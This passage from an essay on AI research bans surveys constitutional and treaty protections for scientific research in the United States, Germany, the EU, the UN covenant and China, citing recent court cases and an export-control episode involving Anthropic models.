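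In June 2026 the Trump administration tested a different power, using export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic shut off access to them altogether. Masnick reported that a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, had prompted the order. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) compared it to the controls on encryption that their organization, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, fought in the 1990s. They argue that restricting access to AI raises the same concerns about free speech, but they accept that real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited rules. Anthropic has since offered newer Fable models to the public, but the episode showed that an export rule can take a model away from Americans too, at least for a while.

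An overbroad law is more likely to fail in court than a narrow one, even when most people support its aim. Minnesota banned AI tools that undress people in photographs, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026. Masnick, writing on the technology site Techdirt, has little sympathy for the tools or for Musk, but calls the law overbroad and "pretty clearly unconstitutional". Legislators drafting a research ban would have to describe a much less familiar harm.

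### Germany and the European Union

German law protects research directly, so a scientist there need not argue that an experiment is a kind of speech. Article 5 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, states that "research and teaching shall be free". The Federal Constitutional Court has interpreted science broadly as any serious and systematic attempt to find the truth, which would include work in a mathematician's notebook and many experiments inside companies. When the Basic Law took effect in 1949, the Allies reserved the power to restrict research with military uses.

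Germany's constitution has no general exception to the freedom of research, but that freedom can give way to other constitutional values, such as life and health. Creating a human embryo for research has been a crime in Germany since 1991, punishable by up to three years in prison. In 2010 the Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops that also applied to scientists. The court accepted that lawmakers may act before anyone knows the long-term risks, which would help a government defend an AI ban.

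The government would still have to show that the ban was proportionate, meaning that it would help achieve its aim, that no milder measure would work as well, and that the burden wasn't excessive. Judges would ask why limits on chips weren't enough. The government could answer that better algorithms weaken those limits every year. That argument might justify restrictions on methods for training frontier models, but it would hardly justify the clause in Article VIII that covers every kind of AI beyond machine learning.

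The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". It binds EU institutions, and national governments when they carry out EU law. Any limit must have a basis in law, respect the core of the right and be proportionate. The guarantee has some force. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary had violated academic freedom with a law that drove most of the Central European University's teaching out of Budapest. But the Charter also bans the reproductive cloning of human beings. That ban is much easier to write than one on AI research, because people can tell whether a cloned child has been born.

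### The UN covenant and China

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, commits governments to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". They may limit it only by law and only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the treaty said that governments need especially strong reasons to restrict the content of research. It also endorsed precaution when a technology might cause unacceptable harm, so both supporters and opponents of an AI ban could cite the committee's statement.

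The covenant would restrain few governments in practice. The committee's opinions aren't binding. The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, and China ratified it in 2001 but hasn't accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee.

China's constitution gives citizens the freedom to do scientific research but bars them from using their freedoms to harm the interests of the state or society. Chinese courts don't strike down laws for violating the constitution, so a researcher there couldn't challenge a ban as Bernstein did. A national law on science already prohibits research that endangers national security or violates scientific ethics.

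China also requires advance approval for some AI research. Under rules in force since December 2023, an ethics committee and then outside experts must review projects on a list that includes developing algorithms that could mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems for uses that put people's safety or health at risk. The list doesn't cover efficiency improvements such as the passage-skipping trick, but officials could add them without the years of litigation that an American agency would expect.

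A Chinese ban would therefore meet little resistance in court. The lack of independent courts is also a drawback for other parties to a treaty, because no judge could force the Chinese government to apply the ban to its own laboratories.
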